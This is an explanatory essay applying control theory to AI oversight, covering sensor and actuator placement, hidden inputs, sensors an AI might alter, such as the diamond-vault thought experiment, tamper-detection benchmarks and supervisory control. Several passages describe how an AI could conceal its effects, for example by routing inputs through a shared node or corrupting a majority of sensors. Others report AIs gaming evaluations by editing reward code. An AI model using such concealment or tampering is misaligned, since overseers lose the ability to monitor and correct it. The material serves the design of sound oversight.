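For first-order systems like this one, Gustavsson and colleagues prove that combining feedback with a test signal gives the best possible accuracy for a given output variance. Alternating between two suitable rules does equally well, and no experiment without feedback can match either unless a is zero. But designing the best feedback requires knowing the coefficients the overseers are trying to find, so they would have to start from a rough estimate and improve it. Still, with the same actuators and sensors, an AI can hide its effect on the warehouse indefinitely by following one fixed rule, or help its overseers measure that effect more accurately than they could without its control.

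## Where should sensors and actuators be placed?

Overseers often decide which parts of an environment an AI may act on and which parts they will measure. In a large organization or a power grid, they rarely know the coefficients in the matrix A, but they may well know which quantities affect which others. Control theorists call a result structural if it requires knowing only this pattern of connections.

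### Lin's conditions

A system can be drawn as a graph with a node for each state variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first affects the second. The system is structurally controllable if at least one choice of non-zero strengths for the arrows makes it controllable. It is then controllable for almost every choice of strengths, because the controllability matrix loses rank only where certain polynomials in the strengths are all zero, and a polynomial that is non-zero somewhere is non-zero almost everywhere.

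C. T. Lin published the conditions for this in 1974. As Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, restate them, a system is structurally controllable exactly when

- a path leads from some input to every state variable, and
- the network has no dilation, which is a set of state variables with fewer nodes pointing into it than it has members. Inputs count among the nodes that point.

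Suppose two accounts get money only from the same budget. These accounts form a dilation. Every change the AI makes to the budget moves both balances in a fixed proportion, so it can't set them separately.

No account has an arrow to itself, although each keeps its balance from month to month. In the discrete-time model, an account that keeps its balance has a coefficient of 1 on the diagonal of A. Subtracting the identity matrix from A removes these 1s without changing which states the AI can reach, because the columns of (A − I)ᵏB are combinations of the columns of B, AB and so on up to AᵏB.

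The conditions for structural observability are those for structural controllability with the arrows reversed. Every state variable needs a path to some sensor, and the network must have no contraction, which is a set of state variables that points to fewer nodes than it has members. For example, two accounts that feed only into one total form a contraction, so a sensor on the total shows their sum but not how much each account contributes.

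*Structural accessibility and structural observability of nonlinear networked systems* (Angulo, Aparicio and Moog, 2018) gives an equivalent form of the second condition for control. It must be possible to cover every state variable with cycles and with paths that start at inputs, so that no two of these cycles or paths share a node.

### Counting inputs with a matching

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási turned this into a way to count the inputs a network needs, which Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) describe in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. A matching is a set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node, so the arrows form separate paths and cycles. The first node of each path has no matching arrow ending at it and needs its own input. The minimum number of independent inputs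 is therefore the number of nodes minus the number of arrows in the largest matching, or 1 if that matching has an arrow ending at every node.

In a chain of six nodes, all five arrows belong to the matching, so one input at the head is enough. In a star, where a central budget feeds five branch accounts, every arrow starts at the center, so a matching can contain only one of them and the AI needs 6 − 1 = 5 inputs.

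| Network | Largest matching | Inputs or sensors needed | Where inputs go | Where sensors go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain of six | 5 arrows | 1 | head | tail |
| center feeding five branches | 1 arrow | 5 | center and any four branches | all five branches |

The minimum number of sensors equals the minimum number of inputs because reversing every arrow swaps starts and ends. Any matching in the original network is therefore still a matching in the reversed one, and the largest matching has the same size. The locations differ because an input goes where no arrow of the matching ends, and a sensor goes where none begins. In the star, the center needs no sensor, since overseers can work out the budget from the growth of a branch account.

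An independent input may have to act at more than one node. In a network of two separate loops, the matching reaches every node and a single input is enough, but it has to act on both loops.

*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) recounts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that sparse, unevenly connected networks are hard to control and dense, evenly connected ones are easier. By the reversal argument, the same is true of observing them. So if an AI could fully control an environment through a few inputs, overseers with a log of the AI's actions could fully observe it through equally few sensors.

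### Nodes with dynamics of their own

Cowan and colleagues accept this mathematics but object to leaving out arrows from nodes to themselves. Most quantities in nature change without outside influence, as when animals die, proteins degrade, or neurons return to rest. If every node decays at its own rate, every node has an arrow to itself. These self-arrows form a matching that covers every node, so one input is enough regardless of the rest of the network.

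Their proof connects a single input to every node, sets all links between nodes to zero and gives the nodes different rates of decay. That system is controllable, so by Lin's argument, so is almost every system with the same pattern. They add that in continuous time, a network in which no node has an arrow to itself cannot settle by itself, because its eigenvalues sum to zero and so cannot all have negative real parts.

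The right count depends on the environment. The matching count above is the better guide for balances, stocks and files, which keep their values until something changes them. Self-dynamics reduce the number of inputs needed only if the rates differ. If the five branches of the star were warehouses that lost goods at exactly the same rate, the AI would still need five inputs.

When the rates differ, a single input must act on a set of nodes from which paths lead to all the others, and a single sensor must read a set of nodes that paths from all the others reach. In the star, the AI can act on the center alone because it reaches all five branches, but the overseers must read every branch because none leads to another node. If instead five branches feed one total, the AI must act on all five and the overseers can read just the total. The AI therefore needs fewer places than the overseers when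 effects spread out from a few sources, and more when effects collect in a few totals.

Nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. In 2013, Liu, Slotine and Barabási proposed a sensor rule for them based on strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Overseers put one sensor in each component that no arrow leaves. Angulo and colleagues prove that this is enough for almost all nonlinear systems with a given pattern of connections, and that actuators correspondingly go in the components that no arrow enters. Dilations and contractions no longer matter because nonlinear terms break the fixed proportions they create between variables. For example, if one variable responds to an input u and another to u plus a small multiple of u³, the two no longer move in a fixed proportion.

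The actuator half of this result is weaker than controllability, because it guarantees only that no quantity computed from the state evolves independently of the inputs. The qualifier "almost all" also matters, since linear systems are among the exceptions. For example, a ledger total is exactly the sum of its entries, a linear relation, so an overseer of accounts who relied on the nonlinear rule would install too few sensors.

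### Placements that only just work

Cowan and colleagues themselves consider it unreasonable to conclude that one input can control any real network. They argue that it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable or almost unobservable.

Suppose two empty warehouses receive the same weekly delivery and keep 90% and 80% of their stock from one week to the next. To leave one item in the first and none in the second after two weeks, the AI has to deliver 10 items to each and then remove 8 from each, which takes an energy of 10² + 8² = 164. If the warehouses keep 90% and 89%, it has to deliver 100 and then remove 89, and the energy rises to 17,921. A sensor on the total stock is also less able to distinguish the warehouses when their rates are close. Moving one item from the second warehouse to the first doesn't change this week's total, and it changes next week's by 0.1 in the first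 case and 0.01 in the second.

The distance between actuators and the rest of the network also affects how much energy control takes. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of brain networks with 90 regions. Once isolated nodes were removed, every network was structurally controllable from a single region, but the energy needed varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. It was lowest for hubs within three links of every other region, and much higher for regions that were five links from some others. Driving about a tenth of the regions, chosen so that every other region was next to one of them, took about as little energy as driving all 90. Adding more hubs was inefficient because hubs mostly connect to one another. By duality, sensors in the reversed network should also be spread out so that no node is far from one,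 rather than clustered at hubs.

Overseers also have to consider the exceptions to "almost every choice of strengths", because an AI might be able to create one. If an AI could make the two warehouses lose stock at the same rate, a sensor on the total would not show how the stock was split between them. Strong structural controllability removes these exceptions by requiring control for every non-zero choice of link strengths, whatever the self-dynamics.

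Ballotta and colleagues explain a test, called zero forcing, for the strong property. Nodes that have an input start out black, and the rest start out white. Whenever a black node points to exactly one white node, that white node turns black, and this continues until no more nodes can change. The property holds exactly when every node ends up black. In the chain, the head turns the next node black, and so on to the tail. In the star, the center points to five white nodes, so the process stops at once unless four of the branches also start out black. The star therefore again needs five inputs, even if every node has its own dynamics.

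For sensors, the same process runs with the arrows reversed. With one sensor on each of the five branches, the process turns the center black, so the overseers can recover the whole state no matter what non-zero strengths the AI gives the links. A single sensor that measures the sum of the branches does not guarantee this.

### Separate routes for hidden inputs

Without a log, overseers must also recover the AI's inputs, which requires at least as many sensors as there are independent hidden inputs. The sensors must also be placed so that each hidden input has a path through the system's connections to its own sensor, and no two of these paths share a node.

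In these two networks, the AI has hidden inputs u₁ and u₂, and the overseers have sensors y₁ and y₂:

```
Passes:

  u₁ → purchases → supplier debt → y₁
  u₂ → wages     → payroll debt  → y₂

Fails:

  u₁ → purchases ↘                  ↗ bank balance → y₁
                   total spending
  u₂ → wages     ↗                  ↘ tax estimate → y₂
```

In the second network, both routes pass through total spending, so the AI can raise purchases by 100 and cut wages by 100 in the same month without either sensor showing it. Adding more sensors downstream of the total would not help, but moving y₂ to wages would, because u₂ would then have a route that avoids the total.

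The condition is necessary because, by Menger's theorem, a network without m separate paths has a set of fewer than m nodes that blocks every route from the inputs to the sensors. The sensors respond to the inputs only through these nodes. Since there are fewer of these nodes than inputs, some sequence of actions has no effect on the sensor readings, as happens with too few sensors. If the separate paths exist, setting every link outside them to zero makes each sensor at the end of a path respond to only one input, so the overseers can recover all the inputs. Because this choice of link strengths works, almost every choice does.

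Separate paths from hidden inputs to sensors are enough only if the overseers know the starting state. In the earlier warehouse example, a hidden input to the stock has a path to the sensor on the storage bill, but it can still mask the standing delivery. Strong observability also rules out this kind of masking.

*Minimum Structural Sensor Placement for Switched Linear Time-Invariant Systems and Unknown Inputs* (Reed, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for placing the fewest sensors when some inputs are unknown. The algorithm also handles systems that switch between several known patterns, as a power grid does when a line fails. It assumes that the unknown inputs follow their own linear dynamics, so each input becomes an extra state variable. The test is then much like Lin's. It requires a path from every state variable and input to a sensor, and a matching that covers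 them all.

This assumption removes the need for separate routes. If u₁ and u₂ in the second network decayed by themselves at different rates, and purchases and wages did too, a single sensor on total spending would almost always be enough to tell u₁ and u₂ apart. That may be a fair model of friction or wind, but an AI can choose its inputs freely. Overseers who used the algorithm to plan for an AI might therefore install one sensor where they need two.

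### Placement for a target

Overseers who need to infer only part of the state can often use fewer sensors, and an AI that steers only part of it can often use fewer actuators. Every target variable still needs a path from an actuator to be steered, or a path to a sensor to be inferred. The second condition now differs between the two tasks. Montanari, Duan and Motter show that steering requires that no set of targets has a dilation in the part of the network on paths from actuators to targets. Inferring requires that no target belongs to any minimal contraction, including one whose other members are not targets.

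As in the earlier five-variable example, the difference comes from the variables that are not targets. In the star without self-dynamics, an AI acting at the center can set one branch account to any value, but the other four move too. In the reversed star, a sensor on the total can't separate one branch from the other four.

An algorithm that places actuators to control a network's whole state can also place sensors to observe it, if run on the network with its arrows reversed. For a target, weak duality guarantees only that sensors that reveal the target become actuators that can steer it when the arrows are reversed. The converse can fail, so an actuator algorithm run on the reversed network may return sensors that don't reveal the target. Montanari and colleagues warn that such algorithms lose their performance guarantees when used this way.

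The sensor problem is also the harder of the two. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly finds a maximum matching gives approximate placements of actuators for targets in any network. As of 2023, no algorithm did the same for sensors, because checking every contraction that might include a target takes too long in a general network. This check is unnecessary if every target has a self-arrow, since such a target cannot belong to a minimal contraction. Placing sensors then becomes a set-cover problem, in which the overseers look for the fewest sensors such that every target has a path to at least one of them.

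In other cases, engineers can test whether strong duality holds and, if it does, still use the actuator algorithm. Montanari and colleagues did this for the neural network of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 5% of the neurons as targets. Strong duality held even though the network has no self-arrows. The algorithm placed sensors on about 1% of the neurons and actuators on about 1.5%.

### How hard it is to find the best places

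Finding the fewest inputs from the pattern of connections alone is quick. The problem becomes much harder when the known strengths of those connections must also be taken into account. Most of the results below assume that P differs from NP, the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions are quick to check.

Olshevsky (2013), in *Minimal Controllability Problems*, looks for the smallest set of variables that an input must affect to make a known system controllable. Each left eigenvector of A defines a combination of state variables that, without input, is multiplied by a fixed number at each step. If the AI acts on none of the variables in that combination, it can't change how the combination evolves. When the eigenvalues are all different, the AI must therefore act on at least one variable from each combination, and any set of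 variables that meets this condition is enough.

This is an instance of the hitting-set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each set in a given list. Hitting set is NP-hard in general, but the sets that arise from eigenvectors might all be easy cases. Olshevsky rules this out by building, for any list of sets, a matrix whose eigenvectors encode that list. For example, the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} becomes a system with eight variables. Hitting every set takes two elements, and the construction always adds one more, so the AI must act on three variables.

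It follows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of c log n of the minimum number of variables, where n is the total number of variables and c is some positive constant. A simple greedy method always matches this limit to within a constant factor. At each step, it adds the variable that most increases the rank of the controllability matrix. By duality, both results also hold for sensors. The worst case seems rare. Ballotta and colleagues report that in Olshevsky's tests on random networks of up to 100 nodes, the greedy method never needed more than two variables and needed only one in over 99% of cases.

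Steering the system to one particular state requires less than full control, but finding the fewest variables to actuate is harder than for full control. Ballotta and colleagues cite a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of 2 to the power (log n)^(1−δ) of the smallest, for any δ above zero. They say this makes even the slightest improvement on actuating every variable intractable, but the theorem doesn't establish that. It doesn't rule out a guarantee of √n, for instance, which grows faster than the excluded factors and would still beat actuating everything.

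Engineers usually have to choose from a list of available devices and can't act on just any variable. The survey describes 2026 work by Ballotta and Joseph that uses an integer linear program to find the smallest adequate subset of such a list. This problem is also NP-complete under certain technical conditions.

| Task | What is known | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| fewest independent inputs, pattern only | fast exact method (matching) | none needed |
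| smallest zero-forcing set | fast to check, NP-hard to find | P ≠ NP |
| fewest variables to act on or measure, strengths known | greedy within a constant times log n; c log n ruled out for some c | P ≠ NP |
| fewest variables for reaching one state | far larger factors ruled out | stronger: some NP problems resist even randomized algorithms in slightly more than polynomial time |
| best k devices by a submodular measure | greedy gets at least 63% of the possible gain | P ≠ NP, for the claim that nothing fast does better |
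| best sensors for a Kalman filter | no constant factor possible | P ≠ NP |

A choice that passes a rank test may still leave part of the state nearly unobservable, so engineers often fix the number of devices and maximize some measure of the Gramian. Summers and colleagues use the fact that the Gramian of a set of actuators is the sum of their individual Gramians, and likewise for sensors. Each device therefore adds a fixed score to the trace of the Gramian. Picking the devices with the highest scores maximizes the trace, but it can leave part of the system unobserved. Suppose two sensors on one account would each contribute 10 to the trace, and a sensor on a second, unconnected account would contribute 1. Overseers who maximize the trace and can place only two sensors would put both on the first account and learn nothing about the second.

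The logarithm of the Gramian's determinant avoids this, because the determinant is zero if any direction is invisible. The logarithm is also submodular, meaning that a device adds less to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If a submodular measure never falls when a device is added, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. In tests on 500 random systems with 25 variables, the greedy choice of seven actuators always beat more than 99.5% of the alternatives.

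Overseers who suspect concealment care most about the smallest eigenvalue of the observability Gramian, which measures how visible the least visible direction is. Summers and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue is not submodular. In their example with actuators, adding the third actuator to the second alone raises the smallest eigenvalue by 0.001, but adding it when the first is also present raises it by 0.033. A greedy method that adds devices one at a time can miss such combinations.

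They also claimed submodularity for a measure based on the average energy needed to reach a random state. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, disproved this with a two-variable system in which adding a pair of actuators lowered the measure by 0.003449 for a smaller set and by 0.003509 for a larger one. The original proof had assumed that if one matrix is at least as large as another in every direction, its square is also at least as large as the other's square, which is not true in general. The greedy method may still work well without submodularity. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) derives bounds that justify using it on two non-submodular measures of the Gramian.

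Overseers with noisy sensors would naturally choose the ones that minimize the Kalman filter's error. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (Ye, Woodford and colleagues, 2020) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a long-run squared error within any constant factor of the best, even if the system is stable and all sensors cost the same. It also shows that the greedy method can do arbitrarily badly with only three state variables. The same limits apply to an attacker choosing which sensors to disable.

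Greedy selection can miss the best pair of sensors. Suppose overseers can install only two sensors to estimate a branch's spending, which has a variance of 100. The first available sensor reads the spending plus a large, unpredictable transfer, the second reads only the transfer, and the third reads the spending with a noise variance of 1. The greedy method picks the third sensor first, because neither of the others reveals much on its own, and ends with an error variance of about 1. The first two sensors together would give the spending exactly.

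Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro (2019) show in *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection* that the guarantee for greedy selection approaches the usual 63% when sensor noise is large compared with the random disturbances to the state. They also caution against using the determinant as a substitute for the error. In 100 random systems with ten variables, choosing three sensors by the determinant gave a squared error up to 13% larger than choosing them by the error itself.

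These limits apply only to finding the best placement, so overseers can still evaluate a given one. For a known linear model, they can quickly compute the Kalman error and the smallest eigenvalue for any set of sensors. With only a map of the connections, they can run the coloring test and look for separate paths. Before giving the AI a new actuator, they can repeat these checks to see whether the existing sensors would still be enough.

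## How many sensors are needed if the AI can alter some of them?

Good sensor placement is of little use if the AI can change what the sensors report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, then search for sequences whose predicted pictures look good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others interfere with the cameras so that the pictures look just as good when the diamond is gone. Because the search ranks sequences only by their predicted pictures, it cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

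The prediction model may have inferred that the cameras would be altered, since that affects what they will show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". Overseers may be able to avoid relying on the model by using the majority reading, if they have enough sensors for the unaltered ones to outnumber the altered ones.

Control theorists represent altered sensors by adding an unknown term to the readings:

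y(k) = Cx(k) + e(k).

A sensor's entry in e(k) is always zero if the AI hasn't altered that sensor, and can be any number if it has. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes only that the set of altered sensors doesn't change over time and has at most q members. Overseers who knew which sensors these were could ignore them. The analysis below assumes that they don't know, but that they have a log of the AI's inputs to the state. If those inputs were hidden, the overseers would need more sensors.

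### Several sensors that read one number

Let x be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the AI can alter at most one sensor, so q = 1.

With two sensors, overseers can trust the readings if they agree, because at least one sensor is unaltered. If the readings differ, the overseers know the AI has altered one sensor but not which, so they can't tell whether the diamond is there. With three sensors, at least two are unaltered and give the same reading, so the majority is always right.

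The same argument works for any number x and any limit q on how many sensors the AI can alter. With 2q + 1 sensors, at least q + 1 show the true value and at most q show any other value. With 2q sensors or fewer, we can split them into two groups of at most q. If one group reads 1 and the other reads 0, the AI could have altered either group, so the overseers can't tell which value is true. Recovering x therefore takes 2q + 1 sensors, while q + 1 are enough to notice any alteration that would mislead the overseers.

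Unaltered sensors rarely agree exactly in practice, but overseers can take the median of 2q + 1 readings, of which the AI can alter at most q. At least q + 1 readings are at or above the median and at least q + 1 are at or below it, so each group includes an unaltered reading. If every unaltered reading of a bank balance is within 50 of the true balance, the median is too.

### Sensors that read different things

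For a general linear system, Fawzi and colleagues prove that overseers can recover the state despite any q altered sensors exactly when the system remains observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. This means that any two different starting states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

The proof again divides the sensors into two groups. Suppose two different starting states could produce the same readings, each with its own set of at most q altered sensors. The difference between the states cannot affect any sensor outside these two sets, so removing at most 2q sensors makes the system unobservable. Conversely, suppose that removing some 2q sensors hides a difference z between starting states. If those sensors are divided into two groups of q, readings in which only the first group responds to z have two possible explanations. The starting state may have been z, with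 the AI suppressing the response in the second group, or zero, with the AI faking the response in the first.

When q is 0, the condition is ordinary observability. No system can tolerate half its sensors being altered, however long the overseers watch. For almost all choices of A and C, the system can tolerate any number of altered sensors less than half the total.

The exceptions include many systems in which effects run in only one direction. The earlier warehouse, with one sensor each on the delivery, the stock and the storage bill, can't tolerate even one altered sensor. Only the bill sensor's readings depend on the starting bill, so a constant error in them looks the same as a different starting bill. Three sensors on the bill would tolerate one alteration, because each one is enough to determine the whole state.

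If the AI can alter up to q sensors, overseers can infer a target quantity only if every difference in the system's state that affects the target changes the readings of more than 2q sensors. In the bank account example, two sensors on the balance and one on the standing payment are enough to infer the payment even if the AI alters one of them. They aren't enough to infer the balance, because a difference in the starting balance alone changes only two of the readings.

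Control can also make a system more tolerant of altered sensors. Suppose the overseers have a trusted controller, with its own protected sensors, that adjusts the warehouse's delivery in response to the stock and the bill. All three variables then affect one another. With a suitable rule, the overseers can work out the whole state from any one of their three sensors' readings over time, so the system tolerates one altered sensor. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a system is controllable through a single input, some feedback rule gives it the maximum tolerance and still lets the designer choose almost freely how fast disturbances fade. Here controllability helps the overseers, but only if they know the rule and the AI can't interfere with the controller.

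### Finding the altered sensors

Overseers can look for the smallest set of altered sensors that would explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues show that this method recovers the state whenever any method can. But finding that set is NP-hard in general, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. Ten altered sensors among 40 could be any of about 848 million sets. Calculating how many altered sensors a given system can tolerate is also hard in general.

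That calculation is easy when the eigenvalues of A all have different magnitudes. Overseers then need to check only that each of the n eigenvectors registers on more than 2q sensors. This works because any difference between two states comes to resemble one of the eigenvectors over time.

To estimate the state itself, overseers can minimize the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have one. This is a convex problem, which computers can solve quickly. When identical sensors all measure one number, the estimate is the median of their readings. The method succeeds if and only if, for every non-zero state, every set of q sensors accounts for less than half of the total response.

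Choosing the estimate with the smallest total discrepancy from the sensor readings can fail if one sensor is much more sensitive than the others. Suppose a warehouse is empty, two counters correctly read 0 items, and an altered scale reads 3 kg, the weight of one item. An estimate of no items gives a total discrepancy of 3, while an estimate of one item gives only 2, so the method wrongly chooses one item. Converting the scale's reading to items fixes the error in this case.

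### How many sensors can the AI reach?

All these guarantees depend on knowing q. If the AI can alter two of the three sensors in the vault, the majority may show a diamond that is gone, and the overseers will conclude that the only accurate sensor is faulty. They can't check q from the readings, because an AI that could alter every sensor could produce any readings in any state. The limit on q has to come from how the sensors are built and what the AI can access.

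Fawzi and colleagues treat the set of altered sensors as fixed because they assume that an attacker takes much longer to gain control of a sensor than it takes to estimate the state. This assumption may be less reasonable if the AI acts quickly, or if the environment changes so slowly that the overseers need months of readings.

The number of sensors matters less than how many the AI could alter together. With nine independent cameras, overseers can rely on a majority vote even if the AI alters four. If all nine send their pictures through two recorders and the AI can reach either one, it can corrupt a majority of the pictures by altering a single recorder. With three cameras on each of three recorders, overseers can take a majority vote of the recorders, which still works if the AI alters one.

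To generalize the theorem, overseers can list every set of sensors that the AI might be able to alter together. They can recover the state if and only if the system remains observable after any two of these sets are removed. The proof is the same as before.

Shared weaknesses also limit the benefit of adding sensors when alterations happen by chance. If each of three sensors has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. A further 0.5% chance that something affects all three raises this to about 0.53%, and adding more sensors with the same weakness cannot bring it below 0.5%.

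Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another of the same kind. The post *some hacky elk ideas* discusses keeping some data out of the predictor's training and using it as a check, and argues that this works best when overseers hold back whole kinds of data that would take separate work to falsify. In the vault, a weight sensor on a separate system might help more than another camera.

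### When every measurement is wrong

If the AI can alter all the sensors, the overseers need information from somewhere else. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether it could come from inside a model trained to predict the measurements. They built four datasets in which each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome:

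| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | a diamond is still in a simulated vault | three properties of the contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% |
| Generated stories | an AI in a story meets its profit target | three inquiries by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | a text meets a condition | three properties of an edited version | 5,313 | 2% |
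| Function correctness | a program is correct | 5 to 10 test results | 113,560 | 4.5% |

A fake positive is a case where every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones without seeing the outcomes in the untrusted part.

The most successful technique used examples of failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then applied the probe to examples where every measurement was positive.

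The researchers scored each technique by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories. On most datasets it fell well short of a classifier trained on the true outcomes, and on function correctness it did worse than simple baselines. The function and text datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, and an AI that never failed would also give the probe no failed attempts to learn from. The researchers also inserted the discrepancies into the data themselves rather than training an AI to tamper.

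A reviewer of the accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, doubted that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. The post concedes that some work is hard to break down into short-term outcomes, such as research that people can evaluate only once it has fully succeeded.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores from a rerun of the probe, 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, but cautions against comparing them directly with the earlier ones. The paper's own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted data but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted data. On the vault, ACE came within 0.01 of the probe without using any untrusted measurements, so it doesn't depend on failed attempts. However, it needs a reasonable lower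 bound on how often the two classifiers should disagree.

Looking for unusual internal activity has been less dependable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tested.

Overseers can detect tampering more easily when they have a record of what the AI did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models transcripts and asked whether the AI had gamed its evaluation. The best model's AUROC was 0.962, and four of the six were 98–100% accurate on cases where an AI had changed the code that computed its reward. Those four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use than on the others. These long records most resemble an AI at work in a real environment.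 Even a perfect detector would not show overseers what the unaltered readings would have been.

Overseers might instead train the AI to report honestly whether the diamond is there. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about the AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. As long as the evaluators are right, an honest AI behaves identically to one that predicts which answers they would accept. The two may give different answers about the diamond once the cameras are wrong. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal activations.

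Experiments haven't settled how likely it is either. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reviews studies that train models to hide knowledge and finds none in which the hiding depends on what the overseer can verify, as it would in the vault.

Overseers may also want to train the AI not to tamper by penalizing it whenever a detector raises an alarm. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, warns that this training changes the behavior the detector has to recognize. A detector's score on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once an AI has trained against it.

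## Is it better to restrict an AI's actions or to add sensors?

Overseers who can't tell what an AI is doing can add sensors or remove some of the actions that confuse them. Two fields study both remedies within the same models. Supervisory control theory deals with whether overseers can enforce a given rule, and goal recognition design deals with how soon they can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. In both, adding sensors helps only if the existing ones miss some difference in what the AI has done. If overseers can see every action and still can't tell what the AI is trying to achieve, more sensors won't help, but restricting its actions might.

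### Rules that overseers can enforce

Supervisory control theory describes a system by its sequence of events, such as "open the valve" or "send the payment", rather than by numerical state variables. Ramadge and Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s for systems ranging from computer operating systems to complex industrial processes, and they survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. A supervisor watches the events and decides which ones to permit next, but there are some events it cannot prevent and some it cannot see.

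Komenda and Masopust point out that "controllable" has a different meaning in this theory. It describes a rule, and the supervisor exercises control. If the overseers are the supervisor and the AI produces the events, controllability refers to how steerable the AI is, not how much influence it has.

Let L be the set of all event sequences that can occur, and K the set of those the rule allows. If K contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence.

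- The rule is controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot prevent can break it. In symbols, KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where Σᵤ is the set of those events.
- The rule is observable if the supervisor never has to treat two histories differently when they look the same. If s and s′ are allowed histories that look the same, and the rule allows a preventable event after s, it must also allow that event after s′ whenever the event can occur there.

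The central theorem is that a supervisor can enforce exactly the rule K if and only if K is controllable and observable. Feng Lin and Wonham contributed the observability condition in 1988. Both conditions are clearly necessary. They are also sufficient, because the supervisor can permit a preventable event whenever some allowed history that fits its observations could continue with that event without breaking the rule. Observability then ensures that the supervisor never permits the event after a history where the rule forbids it, and controllability ensures that the events it can't prevent don't break the rule.

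If the system must always be able to finish a task, every allowed sequence must also be able to continue to a finished one, and any allowed sequence that is finished in the original system must also be finished under the rule. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* gives the example of a drinks machine, where inserting a dollar starts a task that is finished only when the tea comes out.

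### A warehouse with four states

Suppose an AI packs boxes in a warehouse. It may pack new items for customers or returned items for repair, but it must never ship a returned item.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. empty box | pack new item | 2. new item packed |
| 1. empty box | pack return | 3. return packed |
| 2. new item packed | ship | 4. shipped |
| 3. return packed | ship | 4. shipped |

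A box is finished once the AI has shipped it or packed a return in it. If the overseers see every event and can prevent shipping, they can enforce the rule by blocking shipment after "pack return".

If the overseers see every event but cannot prevent shipping, the rule is not controllable, because "pack return" is allowed and "ship" can follow it, which breaks the rule. More sensors wouldn't help because the overseers already know there is a return in the box. If they can prevent the AI from packing returns, they can still enforce a stricter rule, but then the AI can't prepare returns for repair either.

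Suppose a rule allows an AI to ship an item after "pack new item" but not after "pack return". If overseers can prevent shipping but can't tell which kind of packing took place, the rule is controllable but not observable. A sensor that distinguishes the two kinds of packing solves the problem without blocking any action the rule permits.

Restrictions can also solve the problem, but they rule out some useful work. Suppose the overseers can't see what the AI packs but can deny it access to new items or to returns. They can then let it pack and ship only new items, or let it pack only returns and ship nothing. They can enforce either rule, but each forbids work that the other allows. A rule that allowed everything in both would be the original one, which they can't enforce. Without the sensor, the overseers therefore have to choose which work to give up.

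Overseers may have a third option, which is to force certain events to happen before an event they cannot prevent. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) studies supervisors that can do this, proves that a least restrictive one exists, and gives an algorithm for finding it. In the warehouse, overseers who can't stop a truck from leaving might be able to have the box unpacked before it arrives. This option makes up for a lack of control, but it can't replace a missing sensor because the overseers would still have to know which boxes to unpack.

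### How soon an agent's goal shows

Supervisory control requires a rule that separates permitted from forbidden sequences of events. Overseers may instead want to know what an AI is trying to achieve while there is still time to intervene. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) proposed redesigning the environment so that any agent's behavior reveals its goal as early as possible.

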